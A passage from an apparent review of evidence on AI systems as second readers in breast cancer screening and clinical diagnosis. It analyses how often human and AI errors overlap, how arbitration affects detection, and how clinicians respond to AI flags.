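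Fourteen radiologists then examined the 26 cases without knowing who had missed which. They rated the cancers that humans had missed as very likely malignant in 32.5 per cent of readings, compared with 19.5 per cent for those the AI system had missed. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the humans had more often overlooked the cancers they missed, while the AI system had more often misjudged the ones it missed, scoring them below the recall threshold, sometimes only slightly. If so, replacing a human reader with this system would mean missing some small cancers that the human would have found, but finding some larger ones that a tired or distracted reader would have overlooked.

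Twenty-six cases can't support much more than that. Ten of the 11 cancers missed by humans came from a single centre, in Padua, and one radiologist made all the size measurements. The number of discrepant cases is also oddly low. By the published definition, a cancer counted as missed by humans if the AI system flagged it and at least one of several human readers did not. The examinations included 421 cancers, so one would expect far more than 11 to meet that definition. The study also excluded cancers that everyone missed, so it describes what each reader could add to the other but doesn't measure how much their misses overlap.

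The correlation between two readers' scores gives some idea of how often they miss the same cases. In the Dutch data analysed by Mastrianni and colleagues, a radiologist rated each woman's likelihood of cancer from 0 to 100, and an AI system scored the same images. The correlation between their scores was 0.29 for healthy women and 0.45 for women with cancer, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The AI system therefore tended to give lower scores to the cancers that the radiologist also rated low, though with many exceptions. Among women with cancer, either reader's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's (0.45 squared is about 0.20).

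A standard bell-curve model, one of three that Mastrianni and colleagues fit to the data, converts these correlations into rates of shared errors. If two readers each miss 17 per cent of cancers, as in the earlier worked example, a correlation of 0.45 implies that both would miss about 6.4 per cent. That is more than twice the 2.9 per cent expected from independent readers, but less than the 8.65 per cent assumed for two humans. Among healthy women, two readers who each flag 4 per cent and whose scores have a correlation of 0.29 would both flag about 0.5 per cent. In the English records, two human readers both flagged about 2 per cent of women without cancer, so a radiologist and an AI system seem to share far fewer false alarms than two radiologists do.

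The figure for cancers is much less reliable because it comes from one radiologist and only 75 women with cancer. In a larger dataset from Stockholm, which included 873 women with cancer, the correlation on cancers was 0.67, though it was calculated from a radiologist's yes-or-no decisions instead of a graded score. With a correlation of 0.67, the same model gives a joint miss rate of 8.8 per cent, and the advantage over two humans disappears.

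### Written cases and pairs of AI systems

The largest comparison outside imaging, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 sets of physicians' answers from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Five large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. Each physician or model could list up to five diagnoses, and a miss meant that the correct one was not on the list.

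Individual physicians missed the diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and the models missed it in 34 to 54 per cent. A physician diagnosed 30 to 38 per cent of the cases a model missed correctly, and a model did so for 31 to 51 per cent of the cases a physician missed. Physicians and models therefore missed the same case about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Combining one physician with one model still gave better results than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

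The published counts for each pairing can be set side by side:

| First and second reader | Second reader misses, all cases | Second reader misses, cases the first missed | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two English screen readers, first screens | 40% | 85% | 2.1 |
| Two English screen readers, later screens | 48% | 88% | 1.8 |
| Radiologist and AI system, South Korean survivors | 40% | 69% | 1.7 |
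| Physician and language model, written cases | 34–54% | 49–69% | 1.3–1.4 |

The human pairs overlap most, which favours the difference explanation. But the rows come from different patients, tasks and definitions of a miss, so differences between the studies could explain the order as much as differences between the readers. Still, the table shows that errors are not independent in any of these pairings. Very hard cases are hard for both physicians and models. Zöller and colleagues merged the separate answers of five physicians into a single list. When that list lacked the correct diagnosis, the language models supplied it in only 17 to 32 per cent of cases.

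Zöller and colleagues also provide the main evidence on pairs of AI systems. Two models gave the same first-choice diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did, and the gap was widest when both answers were wrong. A second model would therefore be more likely than a physician to repeat the first model's mistake. The models still differed enough that combining all five produced better lists of five diagnoses than any single model did.

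Two readers can miss the same case without giving the same wrong answer. A physician and a model may both miss a case of lupus, for instance, while one suggests an infection and the other a cancer. When several diagnosticians vote, these differing errors do little harm, because the correct diagnosis can still get the most votes. In screening, the only answers are to recall the patient or not, so two readers who both miss a cancer always give the same wrong answer. Part of the benefit that Zöller and colleagues found therefore cannot carry over to mammograms.

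The choice of cases and the age of the models limit how far these results apply. The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to everyday ones, which would help explain why physicians missed half of them. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they found as an upper bound for clinical practice. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are much stronger. A stronger model will presumably miss fewer cases, but physicians could also miss most of the cases it still misses.

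There is even less evidence on two AI systems reading the same mammograms. Jiang and colleagues tested two, GMIC and GLAM, but did not report how many cancers both missed. GMIC missed 32 of the 188 overlooked cancers and GLAM missed 38, so the number missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 32. The models also had much in common, since GLAM builds on GMIC's design and both were trained on the same New York dataset. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' maps of suspicious areas were very similar, but their measure compared how often each brightness value occurred and ignored where it occurred. Two maps could therefore score highly while marking different parts of the breast.

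### What thresholds and follow-up do to the numbers

The overlap between an AI system's misses and a human reader's depends partly on the system's threshold. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) covers 13,896 examinations, 1,254 of them from women with cancer, which an AI system scored from 1 to 10. When the top score counted as a flag, the system detected 79.9 per cent of the cancers and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the women without cancer. With a stricter threshold, chosen to match the first human reader's specificity of 97.6 per cent, it detected 68.3 per cent of the cancers, compared with 68.6 per cent for the human reader.

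At the looser threshold the AI system would share fewer misses with a radiologist, but much of that gain would come from flagging more women. A second radiologist who recalled 9 per cent of healthy women would also catch more of the cancers the first reader missed. A fair test of whether an AI system errs differently therefore holds its false alarm rate equal to that of the human reader it would replace, but few comparisons do this. False alarm rates can also vary widely with the threshold. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven screening studies and found that, with one product, raising the threshold from 3 to 9 out of 10 cut false alarms from 72 to 11 per cent of all examinations. Missed cancers rose from 0.02 to 0.12 per cent of all examinations. These shares are small because fewer than one in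 a hundred women screened has cancer.

Follow-up matters at least as much. Two of the seven studies counted only cancers found at screening. Such a study records no misses by human double reading, so it can't record any joint misses with an AI system, however similar their errors are. Another study in the review, by Raya-Povedano and colleagues in Spain, included 98 cancers found at screening and 15 interval cancers found during two years of follow-up. At a threshold of 7, the AI system detected all 98 cancers found at screening but missed 13 of the 15 interval cancers, which the human readers had also missed. Without the follow-up, the study would have shown no misses by the AI system.

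The Norwegian data show a milder version of the same pattern. The AI system gave its top score to 92.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening but to only 40 per cent of interval cancers. Some of this gap surely reflects a shared blind spot, but *Establishing a Gold Standard for Test Sets* points out that an interval cancer may not be visible on the earlier mammogram. Counting every interval cancer as a miss therefore overstates the number of joint misses, while excluding them all leaves out the misses that matter most. The best available remedy is for radiologists to re-examine the earlier images and judge what was visible, as the Sydney reviewers did, although they inevitably do so with hindsight.

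### Measuring overlap in a working service

Amoei and colleagues propose that before a hospital adopts a language model for diagnosis, it should measure on its own cases how often the model and its clinicians make errors together. In their audit, clinicians first record a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then works from the same information, and assessors score both against a reference standard agreed in advance. Every case goes into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. The hospital can then estimate how many clinician errors the model could correct from the cases only the clinician got wrong, and the risk of relying on the model from those only the model got wrong.

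In the example described earlier, the human and the model both erred in 1.5 per cent of 1,000 cases, against 0.71 per cent expected by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.5 per cent, or about 1.3 to 3.5 times the expected figure. The whole interval lies above the proposed limit of 1.2 times, so the hospital would reject the model. If the interval had included the limit, Amoei and colleagues would advise the hospital to assess more cases or restrict the model to the types of case where its errors overlap less with the human's. They also recommend a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. As far as they know, no site has published such an audit for a language model.

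The proposed limit seems badly suited to deciding whether a second human is necessary. Every pairing in the table above exceeds 1.2, including the two human readers used in English screening, so applying the limit consistently would also rule out human double reading. For reader replacement, the useful comparison is between the human-AI pair and the human pair it would replace, on the same cases and with a similar number of false alarms.

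Even a good audit of this kind measures two readers who never see each other's answers, and they may miss more of the same cases once they do. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which a language model and a clinician worked on the same cases. In a later analysis of 58 of these cases, the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48 per cent of the time when it answered second, but only 3 per cent when it answered first. The sample is small, and a model that repeats the clinician's list can still add the correct diagnosis. But the gap is so large that the model's opinion was very unlikely to be independent when it answered second.

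A little copying can undo much of the benefit. In the audit example, the clinician errs in 9.5 per cent of cases. Suppose the model adopts the clinician's answer in a random tenth of cases and otherwise behaves as before. Joint errors would rise from 1.5 to 2.3 per cent of cases, even though neither the clinician nor the model had become less accurate when working alone. The same problem arises when clinicians defer to a model.

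AI help can make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer-diagnosis experiment in which participants without AI help were right 67.8 per cent of the time. Majority votes among them were right 70.5 per cent of the time, but would have reached 75.6 per cent if their errors had been independent. Among participants who had AI help while making their diagnoses, a score for how often people made the same errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7. One possible reason is that the AI system corrected mistakes that many people would have made, leaving more individual ones. However, the score only compares people with each other, so it does not show whether their errors became more like the AI system's. That kind of similarity would weaken a pair made up of one human and one AI system.

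For this reason, Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, and again after every significant update. In daily use, they would have clinicians commit to a judgement before seeing the model's answer, and would send any disagreement to a second clinician who has seen neither opinion.

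## What happens when the two readers disagree

An AI system that flags a cancer helps the woman only if someone then recalls her. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on the archived mammograms of 115,973 women from five English services and compared its decisions with those of the original readers. They followed the women's records for 39 months, so the cancers they counted include interval cancers and those found at the next screen, about three years later. The system flagged 54.1 per cent of these cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the original first readers. It also flagged more women overall, 6.5 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent.

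Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader's decision with the AI system's. Detection rose by 17.7 per cent, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, at services that arbitrate every proposed recall, and by 20.2 per cent at services that arbitrate only disagreements. The human-AI pairs found 231 cancers that the human pairs missed, but missed 40 that the human pairs found.

In this simulation, however, a cancer counts as detected if either reader flagged it, whether it would have gone to arbitration or straight to a clinic. Kelly and colleagues had to count this way because no arbitrator saw the AI system's flags at the time. The 17.7 per cent gain therefore assumes that arbitrators would have upheld every correct flag.

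### Detection before and after arbitration

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) added the missing step. It used the same Google system and the records of 50,000 women from two London services, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions, mainly for breast implants and non-standard sets of images. Every woman was included in both arms of the study. The human arm used the decisions of her two original readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI system's.

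Whenever a service's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 arbitrated the case afresh, for a total of 8,732 arbitrations. Each pair looked at the woman's current mammograms and any earlier ones. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI system had drawn around suspicious areas. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

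The table gives the percentage of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the percentage that still led to recall afterwards. The last row gives the specificity at each stage.

| | Number | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at that screen | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
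| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The human pairs flagged 403 cancers and the human-AI pairs 473, an increase of 17 per cent, which closely matches the simulation by Kelly and colleagues. After arbitration the totals were 347 and 356, an increase of less than 3 per cent that could easily be due to chance.

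Nearly all of the lost gain was in interval and next-round cancers. The human-AI pairs flagged 124 of these, of which 31 led to recall. The human pairs flagged 51, of which 21 led to recall. The original arbitrators had dismissed those 51 or the clinic had found nothing, yet two in five led to recall this time, compared with one in four for the human-AI pairs. The rules may explain part of the difference. At one of the services, two flags send a woman straight to the clinic, and two humans agree more often than a human and an AI system do.

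Warren and colleagues set out to show that sensitivity and specificity were no more than five percentage points worse in the AI arm than in the human arm, and the AI arm met that standard easily. This result is useful for a service short of radiologists. But it gives little support to the hope that an AI second reader will find cancers years earlier, and Warren and colleagues conclude that the AI reader did not do so after arbitration.

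A small extension of the earlier formula for joint misses shows how so much of the gain can disappear. Let J be the joint miss rate, F₁ the share of cancers that only the first reader flags, and F₂ the share that only the second reader flags. Let u₁ and u₂ be the shares of those flags that arbitrators uphold. If only disagreements go to arbitration, then

cancers missed after arbitration = J + (1 − u₁)F₁ + (1 − u₂)F₂

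In the earlier worked example, each reader missed 17 per cent of cancers. Two humans jointly missed 8.65 per cent, and a human and an AI system jointly missed 3.85 per cent. If arbitrators uphold 80 per cent of correct flags from any reader, the final miss rates are 12.0 per cent for the two humans and 9.1 per cent for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair still does better. If arbitrators uphold only half of the correct flags raised by the AI system alone, the mixed pair misses 13.1 per cent, more than the two humans. The two pairs have equal miss rates when arbitrators uphold about 58 per cent of those flags.

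The second reader's ability to find different cancers therefore explains the benefit of double reading only if the arbitrators also recognise those cancers.

### The cancers that arbitrators overruled

The AI system correctly recalled 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators then returned to routine screening. The programme had originally found 13 of these cancers at that screen, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, Xi and Golden (2026) describe these decisions as mistakes by the human panels.

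That is true of the outcome, but "correctly" means only that the woman turned out to have cancer, and the system had not always marked the right place. Specialists outside the panels had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

| AI system's boxes | Women |
|---|---:|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and elsewhere too | 20 |
| On one of several cancers but not another | 4 |
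| Not on the cancer | 36 |

For the 36 women in the last row, the arbitrators may well have been right that the marked area was harmless. A recall would have helped only if the clinic had come across the real cancer while checking something else. The cases in the second row are also difficult for an arbitrator, who has to pick out the one box that matters. The system drew an average of 1.27 false boxes for each of the 93 women, compared with 0.12 for women without cancer.

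Earlier mammograms probably played a part as well. Human readers compare the new images with the old ones, while this AI system analyses only the new ones. A shadow that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, so an arbitrator with the old images can dismiss it for a reason the system cannot take into account. Earlier images were available for 75 per cent of the 93 women, compared with about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. When these were available, arbitrators said they had changed the decision for 66 per cent of the overruled cancers, but also for 60 per cent of all arbitrations in the AI arm. The comparison with old images may therefore explain less than the difference in availability suggests.

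The AI system wrongly recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it in 2,307 of those cases (74 per cent). Had they upheld every AI flag they dismissed, including those for the 93 cancers, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. Actual recalls in the AI arm involved about four healthy women for each woman with cancer. Accepting all the dismissed flags would therefore have been wrong by the service's ordinary standards. If the arbitrators failed, it was in not picking out the 93 cancers from some 2,400 flags.

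The software gave the readers little help. It showed boxes but no scores, so a finding that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one far above it. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each box, having the system analyze earlier images too, and telling readers how past cases turned out. These are sensible ideas, but the study did not test them.

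Arbitrators overrule human readers on cancers too. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists read every mammogram and no AI system was involved. Of 911 interval cancers, 117 (12.8 per cent) were in women whom at least one radiologist had flagged but who were then dismissed at consensus. The Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* gives nearly the same figure. Radiologists had discussed 26.1 per cent of the interval cancers at a consensus conference after the previous screen but investigated only 13.5 per cent further, which implies that they dismissed 12.6 per cent.

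In Norway, women whose flag was dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both radiologists had cleared. Some of these tumours may have been outside the area the radiologist had flagged. But a dismissed flag is still a sign of higher risk, and the usual protocol includes no follow-up until the next screen.

### How the arbitration rules change the result

Programmes differ in which cases they arbitrate and who decides. Three of the five English services that Kelly and colleagues studied arbitrated only disagreements, and the other two arbitrated every proposed recall. The share of women whose cases went to arbitration ranged from 2.7 to 12.1 per cent. In Norway the two radiologists discuss the case themselves and consult a third if they cannot agree. In the Australian programme a third, highly experienced reader settles disagreements, according to *Performance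 of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*.

Which cases a service sends to arbitration matters more when one reader is an AI system. One of the London services that Warren and colleagues studied arbitrated only disagreements, and replacing the second reader with AI raised its arbitrations by 142 per cent, from 891 to 2,158. The other arbitrated every proposed recall, and its arbitrations rose by 22 per cent, from 2,558 to 3,125. At the first service, a woman flagged by both readers goes straight to the clinic, while a woman flagged by only one goes to arbitration. A human and an AI system flag different women more often than two humans do, so more cases there needed arbitration. The second service already arbitrated every case that either reader flagged, so only the extra flags added to its load.

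The same rules may partly explain an improvement that appears to come from the AI system. At the first service, recalls fell from 4.3 to 3.7 per cent and specificity rose from 96.4 to 97.0 per cent, while neither changed appreciably at the second. Human readers share many false alarms, as the larger English records showed, and the first service sends these women to the clinic without a further check. When an AI system replaces one of the human readers, more of these cases go to arbitrators, who clear most of the women. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra arbitration, and the service might get some of it just by arbitrating the cases that both human readers recall.

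The threshold also affects the arbitration load. Warren and colleagues used one that balanced sensitivity, specificity and the number of arbitrations. A stricter one would have produced fewer disagreements, but it would also have brought fewer early cancers to arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations may underestimate how much arbitration an AI reader creates. But AI triage does not necessarily increase the load. In the Swedish trial MASAI, the rate of consensus meetings was about the same with AI (3.8 per cent) as without (3.7 per cent), according to ScienceBlog's *ai catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

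### Distrust, or findings that are hard to see

Warren's arbitrators were judging old cases, and no patient's care depended on their decisions. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, where a flag from either radiologist or from the AI system led to a consensus discussion, shows what happened in a working service. It covered 54,991 women, and its software came from the company Lunit. The study's main analysis found slightly more cancers with one radiologist and the AI system than with two radiologists. In a follow-up analysis published in 2025, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, broke the recalls down by who had flagged the woman:

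| Radiologists who flagged | AI system flagged | Women | Recalled | PPV among recalled |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Yes | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% (19 of 86) |
| One | No | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% (9 of 263) |
| One | Yes | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% (61 of 244) |
| Two | No | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% (9 of 360) |
| Two | Yes | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% (137 of 400) |

Radiologists in the discussion recalled women three times as often after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI system alone, although recalls after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to reveal a cancer. Lunit (2025) called the result a "trust gap" between radiologists and AI. Dembrower and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, also suggest that radiologists rely less on a machine than on a colleague, but allow that the AI system's findings may be "less obvious for a radiologist".

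The comparison between the first two rows is less fair than it looks. Both radiologists had cleared the women flagged only by the AI system, while one of the two had cleared the women flagged only by a radiologist. The radiologists who discuss these cases would probably side with two colleagues more often than with one, even if they had no opinion about machines.

When the number of radiologists who flagged a woman is held constant, however, the recall rates do not suggest that participants in the discussion ignored the AI system. Among women whom one radiologist had flagged, they recalled 14.2 per cent if the AI system had cleared them and 38.6 per cent if it had flagged them. Among those whom both radiologists had flagged, the figures were 57.2 and 82.6 per cent respectively. Either the participants gave the AI system's opinion considerable weight, or the findings it flagged looked more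 suspicious to them anyway.

The very low PPVs for radiologists also need careful interpretation. The 2.5 per cent in the fourth row covers only cases that both radiologists flagged and the AI system did not, and the system had already flagged most of the cancers, so the figure does not measure ordinary double reading. Combining the fourth and fifth rows gives a PPV of about 19 per cent for cases that both radiologists flagged, close to the 21 per cent that the Norwegian figures imply for recalls after both radiologists had flagged a woman.

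The higher PPV of AI-only flags does not prove that the discussion was too strict with those flags. If the participants recalled too few AI-flagged women, those recalled would tend to be the clearest cases, and the PPV would be high. But the PPV could also be high if the discussion was not too strict, because it is an average over the recalled women and does not show how suspicious the least suspicious of them was.

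A panel can apply the same standard to both readers and still recall a smaller share of AI-only flags than of flags from a single radiologist, with a higher PPV. Suppose that it recalls every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 2 per cent, and that it judges those chances correctly. Out of 1,000 AI-only flags, 40 each carry a 25 per cent chance of cancer and the other 960 half a per cent, so the panel recalls 4 per cent of the women, with a PPV of 25 per cent. Out of 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, 140 each carry a 3.5 per cent chance and the rest half a per cent, so the panel recalls 14 per cent, with a PPV of 3.5 per cent. These figures resemble the Swedish ones.

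Now suppose that a further 100 of the AI-only flags carry a 10 per cent chance of cancer instead of half a per cent, and that the panel dismisses them because it requires a 20 per cent chance before acting on an AI-only flag. The recall rate and the PPV stay the same, but the panel has dismissed about 14 cancers instead of about 5. Only follow-up of the dismissed women can reveal this, and Dembrower and colleagues planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed.

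The London data already include such follow-up. Of the 2,400 women whom arbitrators cleared after an AI flag, 93 (about 3.9 per cent) had a cancer within 39 months. Subtraction from the published rates gives roughly 1.5 per cent for women in the AI arm whom only the first reader had flagged and arbitrators cleared, and 0.6 per cent for women whom neither reader had flagged. So the AI system's flags contained information that the arbitrators did not fully use. Part of the gap arose because the system sometimes marked the wrong place on the image. Counting only cancers that it had located would reduce the 3.9 per cent to a little over 2, though nobody made the same deduction for the human flags.

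A German study found a weaker form of the Swedish pattern. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added a different AI system, Transpara, to double reading for 15,356 women. Their totals imply that the consensus conference recalled 149 of the 861 women whom only the AI system had flagged (17 per cent) and found 10 cancers, a PPV of 6.7 per cent. It recalled 414 of the 1,041 women whom only humans had flagged (40 per cent) and found 13 cancers, a PPV of 3.1 per cent.

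The conference consisted of the two original readers and a programme director. A radiologist who had flagged a woman could therefore argue for the finding, but when only the AI system had flagged her, two of the three people deciding had already cleared her. This puts AI-only flags at a disadvantage even if everyone present thinks highly of the software.

The cancers in the German study also give some support to the idea that AI-only findings are harder for people to see. Four of the nine invasive cancers that only the AI system flagged were purely lobular, a type that often distorts the surrounding tissue without forming a distinct lump. The system detected 13 of the study's 14 lobular cancers, while an average reader detected 7. The exact rates are uncertain with so few cases, but this is what one would expect if the system's advantage came partly from detecting signs that radiologists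 tend to overlook.

Some evidence also points to distrust. In a survey after the London study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. One did not trust it at all, and five chose a higher option. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits that are often harmless), and twelve complained that it was unreliable for women with earlier images. These complaints are specific and concern real weaknesses, so it is hard to call them prejudice.

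The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. An arbitrator who sees nothing suspicious inside a box the system has marked can either recall the woman because of the system's track record or return her to routine screening. An arbitrator who returns her has both failed to see the finding and declined to rely on the system. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show arbitrators the same findings, attributed sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to a machine.

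### Whether the second human leaves or moves

In the AI arm of the London study, arbitrators reviewed the images of 5,283 of the 45,602 women (11.6 per cent). At least three humans saw each of these women's images, the first reader and the two arbitrators. One human saw the images of each of the other 88 per cent. Reader replacement as Warren and colleagues tested it therefore removes the second human from most cases and moves human effort to the disputed ones.

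Under this protocol, the AI system cannot get a woman recalled unless a human agrees, either the first reader or the arbitrators. But if the AI system and the first reader both clear her, no second human checks the result, so some cancers that a second human would have caught are missed. Three of the 352 cancers that the programme originally found would have been missed this way. In the larger simulation by Kelly and colleagues, 35 of the 40 cancers missed this way were high-risk, meaning invasive or high-grade.

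However, the system brought more cancers to further human review than the second reader it replaced. In the AI arm, neither reader flagged 250 of the 723 cancers, compared with 320 in the human arm. The arbitrators then dismissed most of the additional cancers.

Removing the arbitrators as well would not be a simple remedy. If every flag had led to recall, the AI arm would have recalled nearly 13 per cent of women, compared with 3.9 per cent after arbitration. The human arm would have recalled a little over 9 per cent. At this threshold, a pair that includes the AI system relies on human arbitration even more than two humans do. Warren and colleagues mention the narrower option of sending women straight to recall when the system is very confident. That would bypass the arbitrators only where the system is least likely to be wrong, but it would probably not catch many of the faint early cancers.

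The study therefore compares two ways of using human readers, so it cannot show how a service would perform with no second human at any stage. It is evidence against the view that a human must read every mammogram a second time, because the AI arm matched the human arm without that second reading. The case for human judgement is stronger at arbitration, where people dismissed most of the false alarms, although they also dismissed most of the early cancers.

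Replacing the second human reader with AI also changes which staff a service needs. Warren and colleagues estimate that replacement would cut reading time by 36 per cent at one service and 44 per cent at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. With that assumption, their published counts seem to give a cut of only about a third at each service, in line with the 32 per cent that Kelly and colleagues calculated for five services. Kelly and colleagues also note that some services let radiographers do screening reads but not arbitration. At such a service, replacement could free radiographers' time while giving radiologists, who are in short supply, more cases to arbitrate.

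## How clinicians behave when the other reader is a machine

A radiologist who knows that an AI system is reading the same mammograms may accept its opinion too readily, dismiss it too readily, or search the images less carefully because the system will check them too. Any of these would change how many cancers the pair misses, even if each reader were just as accurate alone. The low recall rates described earlier for AI-only flags look like dismissal, but those flags also differed from the radiologists' flags in what they marked. Several experiments try to separate the effect of a flag's source from the effect of what it marks.

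### Following a radiologist or an AI system

The experiment closest to screening practice is *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which a team based mainly in Strasbourg published in January 2026. Five radiologists and an AI system first marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers. For each case, the researchers randomized whether the second reader saw marks from the AI system or from one of the five radiologists, and whether the reader was told the source. Marks from both sources looked the same. Because second readers saw these marks, they did not read blind. They could keep, remove or add marks, and their decision was final, without arbitration.

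| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Specificity, first reading | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI system | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The final decisions were worse on both measures when the AI system read first, but for different reasons. The researchers had set the system's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which left it with many more false alarms than the radiologists. Its specificity was 13 percentage points lower than theirs at the first reading. The second readers removed many of its false alarms, which narrowed the gap to 4 points in the final decisions. The remaining gap therefore reflects the system's own false alarms.

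Overall, the odds of a correct final decision were about a quarter lower when the first reading came from the AI system than when it came from a radiologist. When the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds were about twice as high with the AI system. They infer that radiologists examine an AI system's opinion more critically than a colleague's.

This inference depends on the AI system's mistakes having been as hard to spot as the radiologists', and they probably were not. Second readers corrected 63 per cent of the system's false alarms on large, benign calcifications but only 21 per cent of those on benign masses. Some of its marks enclosed tissue in which two radiologists later found nothing unusual. A radiologist would seldom make that kind of mistake, and a colleague would easily catch it whoever had made it.

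Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 per cent of readings when they were told who had read the case first, and in 13.6 per cent when they were not. However, these figures combine cases that the AI system read first with cases that a radiologist read first, so knowing the source could help just as much when checking a colleague's reading as when checking a machine's.

The gap in sensitivity arose because second readers dismissed correctly marked cancers 13 times, and all 13 marks were the AI system's. About 184 readings of cancers followed the AI system, so these dismissals lowered sensitivity by 7 percentage points. Without them, final sensitivity would have been about 92 per cent, slightly higher than after a radiologist. Distrust of the machine is a poor explanation, because the second reader knew the source in seven of the dismissals and did not in the other six. Some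 readers may have guessed it, however, from the number of false alarms. Most of the dismissed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Four people read each case, so the 13 dismissals could involve as few as four cancers.

More than a third of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Adjusted to a normal screening population, the results imply that second readers would recall 17 per cent of women when the first reader was a radiologist and 21 per cent when it was the AI system. Both rates are several times the usual one, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

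### The same advice under two labels

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of the adviser's identity more cleanly by giving participants identical advice and changing only its supposed source. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

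Radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from a machine, but the label had no clear effect on their diagnoses, and wrong advice misled them about as often under either label. They were about 40 per cent more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice. Each received wrong advice twice; 27.5 per cent gave the wrong diagnosis both times, and 28.3 per cent resisted the advice both times. The other physicians were more easily misled.

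*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result from a second experiment, which used only correct advice. Physicians were somewhat more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, by about 3 percentage points among radiologists and 4 among the others. They rated the advice the same under both labels, but radiologists felt more confident in their diagnoses when they thought it came from an AI system. Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether physicians judged well when to trust AI or were generally willing to follow it.

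van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, measured hesitation as well as agreement. They asked 46 people without medical expertise to accept or reject advice about whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. Participants accepted advice equally often from an AI system and from other participants, but took about 90 milliseconds longer over the AI system's. A statistical model of their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before deciding either way. The delay persisted in a second experiment, which attributed the human advice to expert radiologists.

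A general prejudice against machines is therefore unlikely to explain why Swedish radiologists recalled women three times as often when a colleague had flagged them as when the AI system had. Two other kinds of distrust remain possible, because these experiments could not have detected them. One is learned from working with a particular system and seeing its false alarms, as the London arbitrators had. The other is social, since the colleague who raised the flag may be in the room to defend it during a consensus discussion, whereas the "experienced radiologist" in the experiments was a stranger on a screen.

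### Following wrong advice

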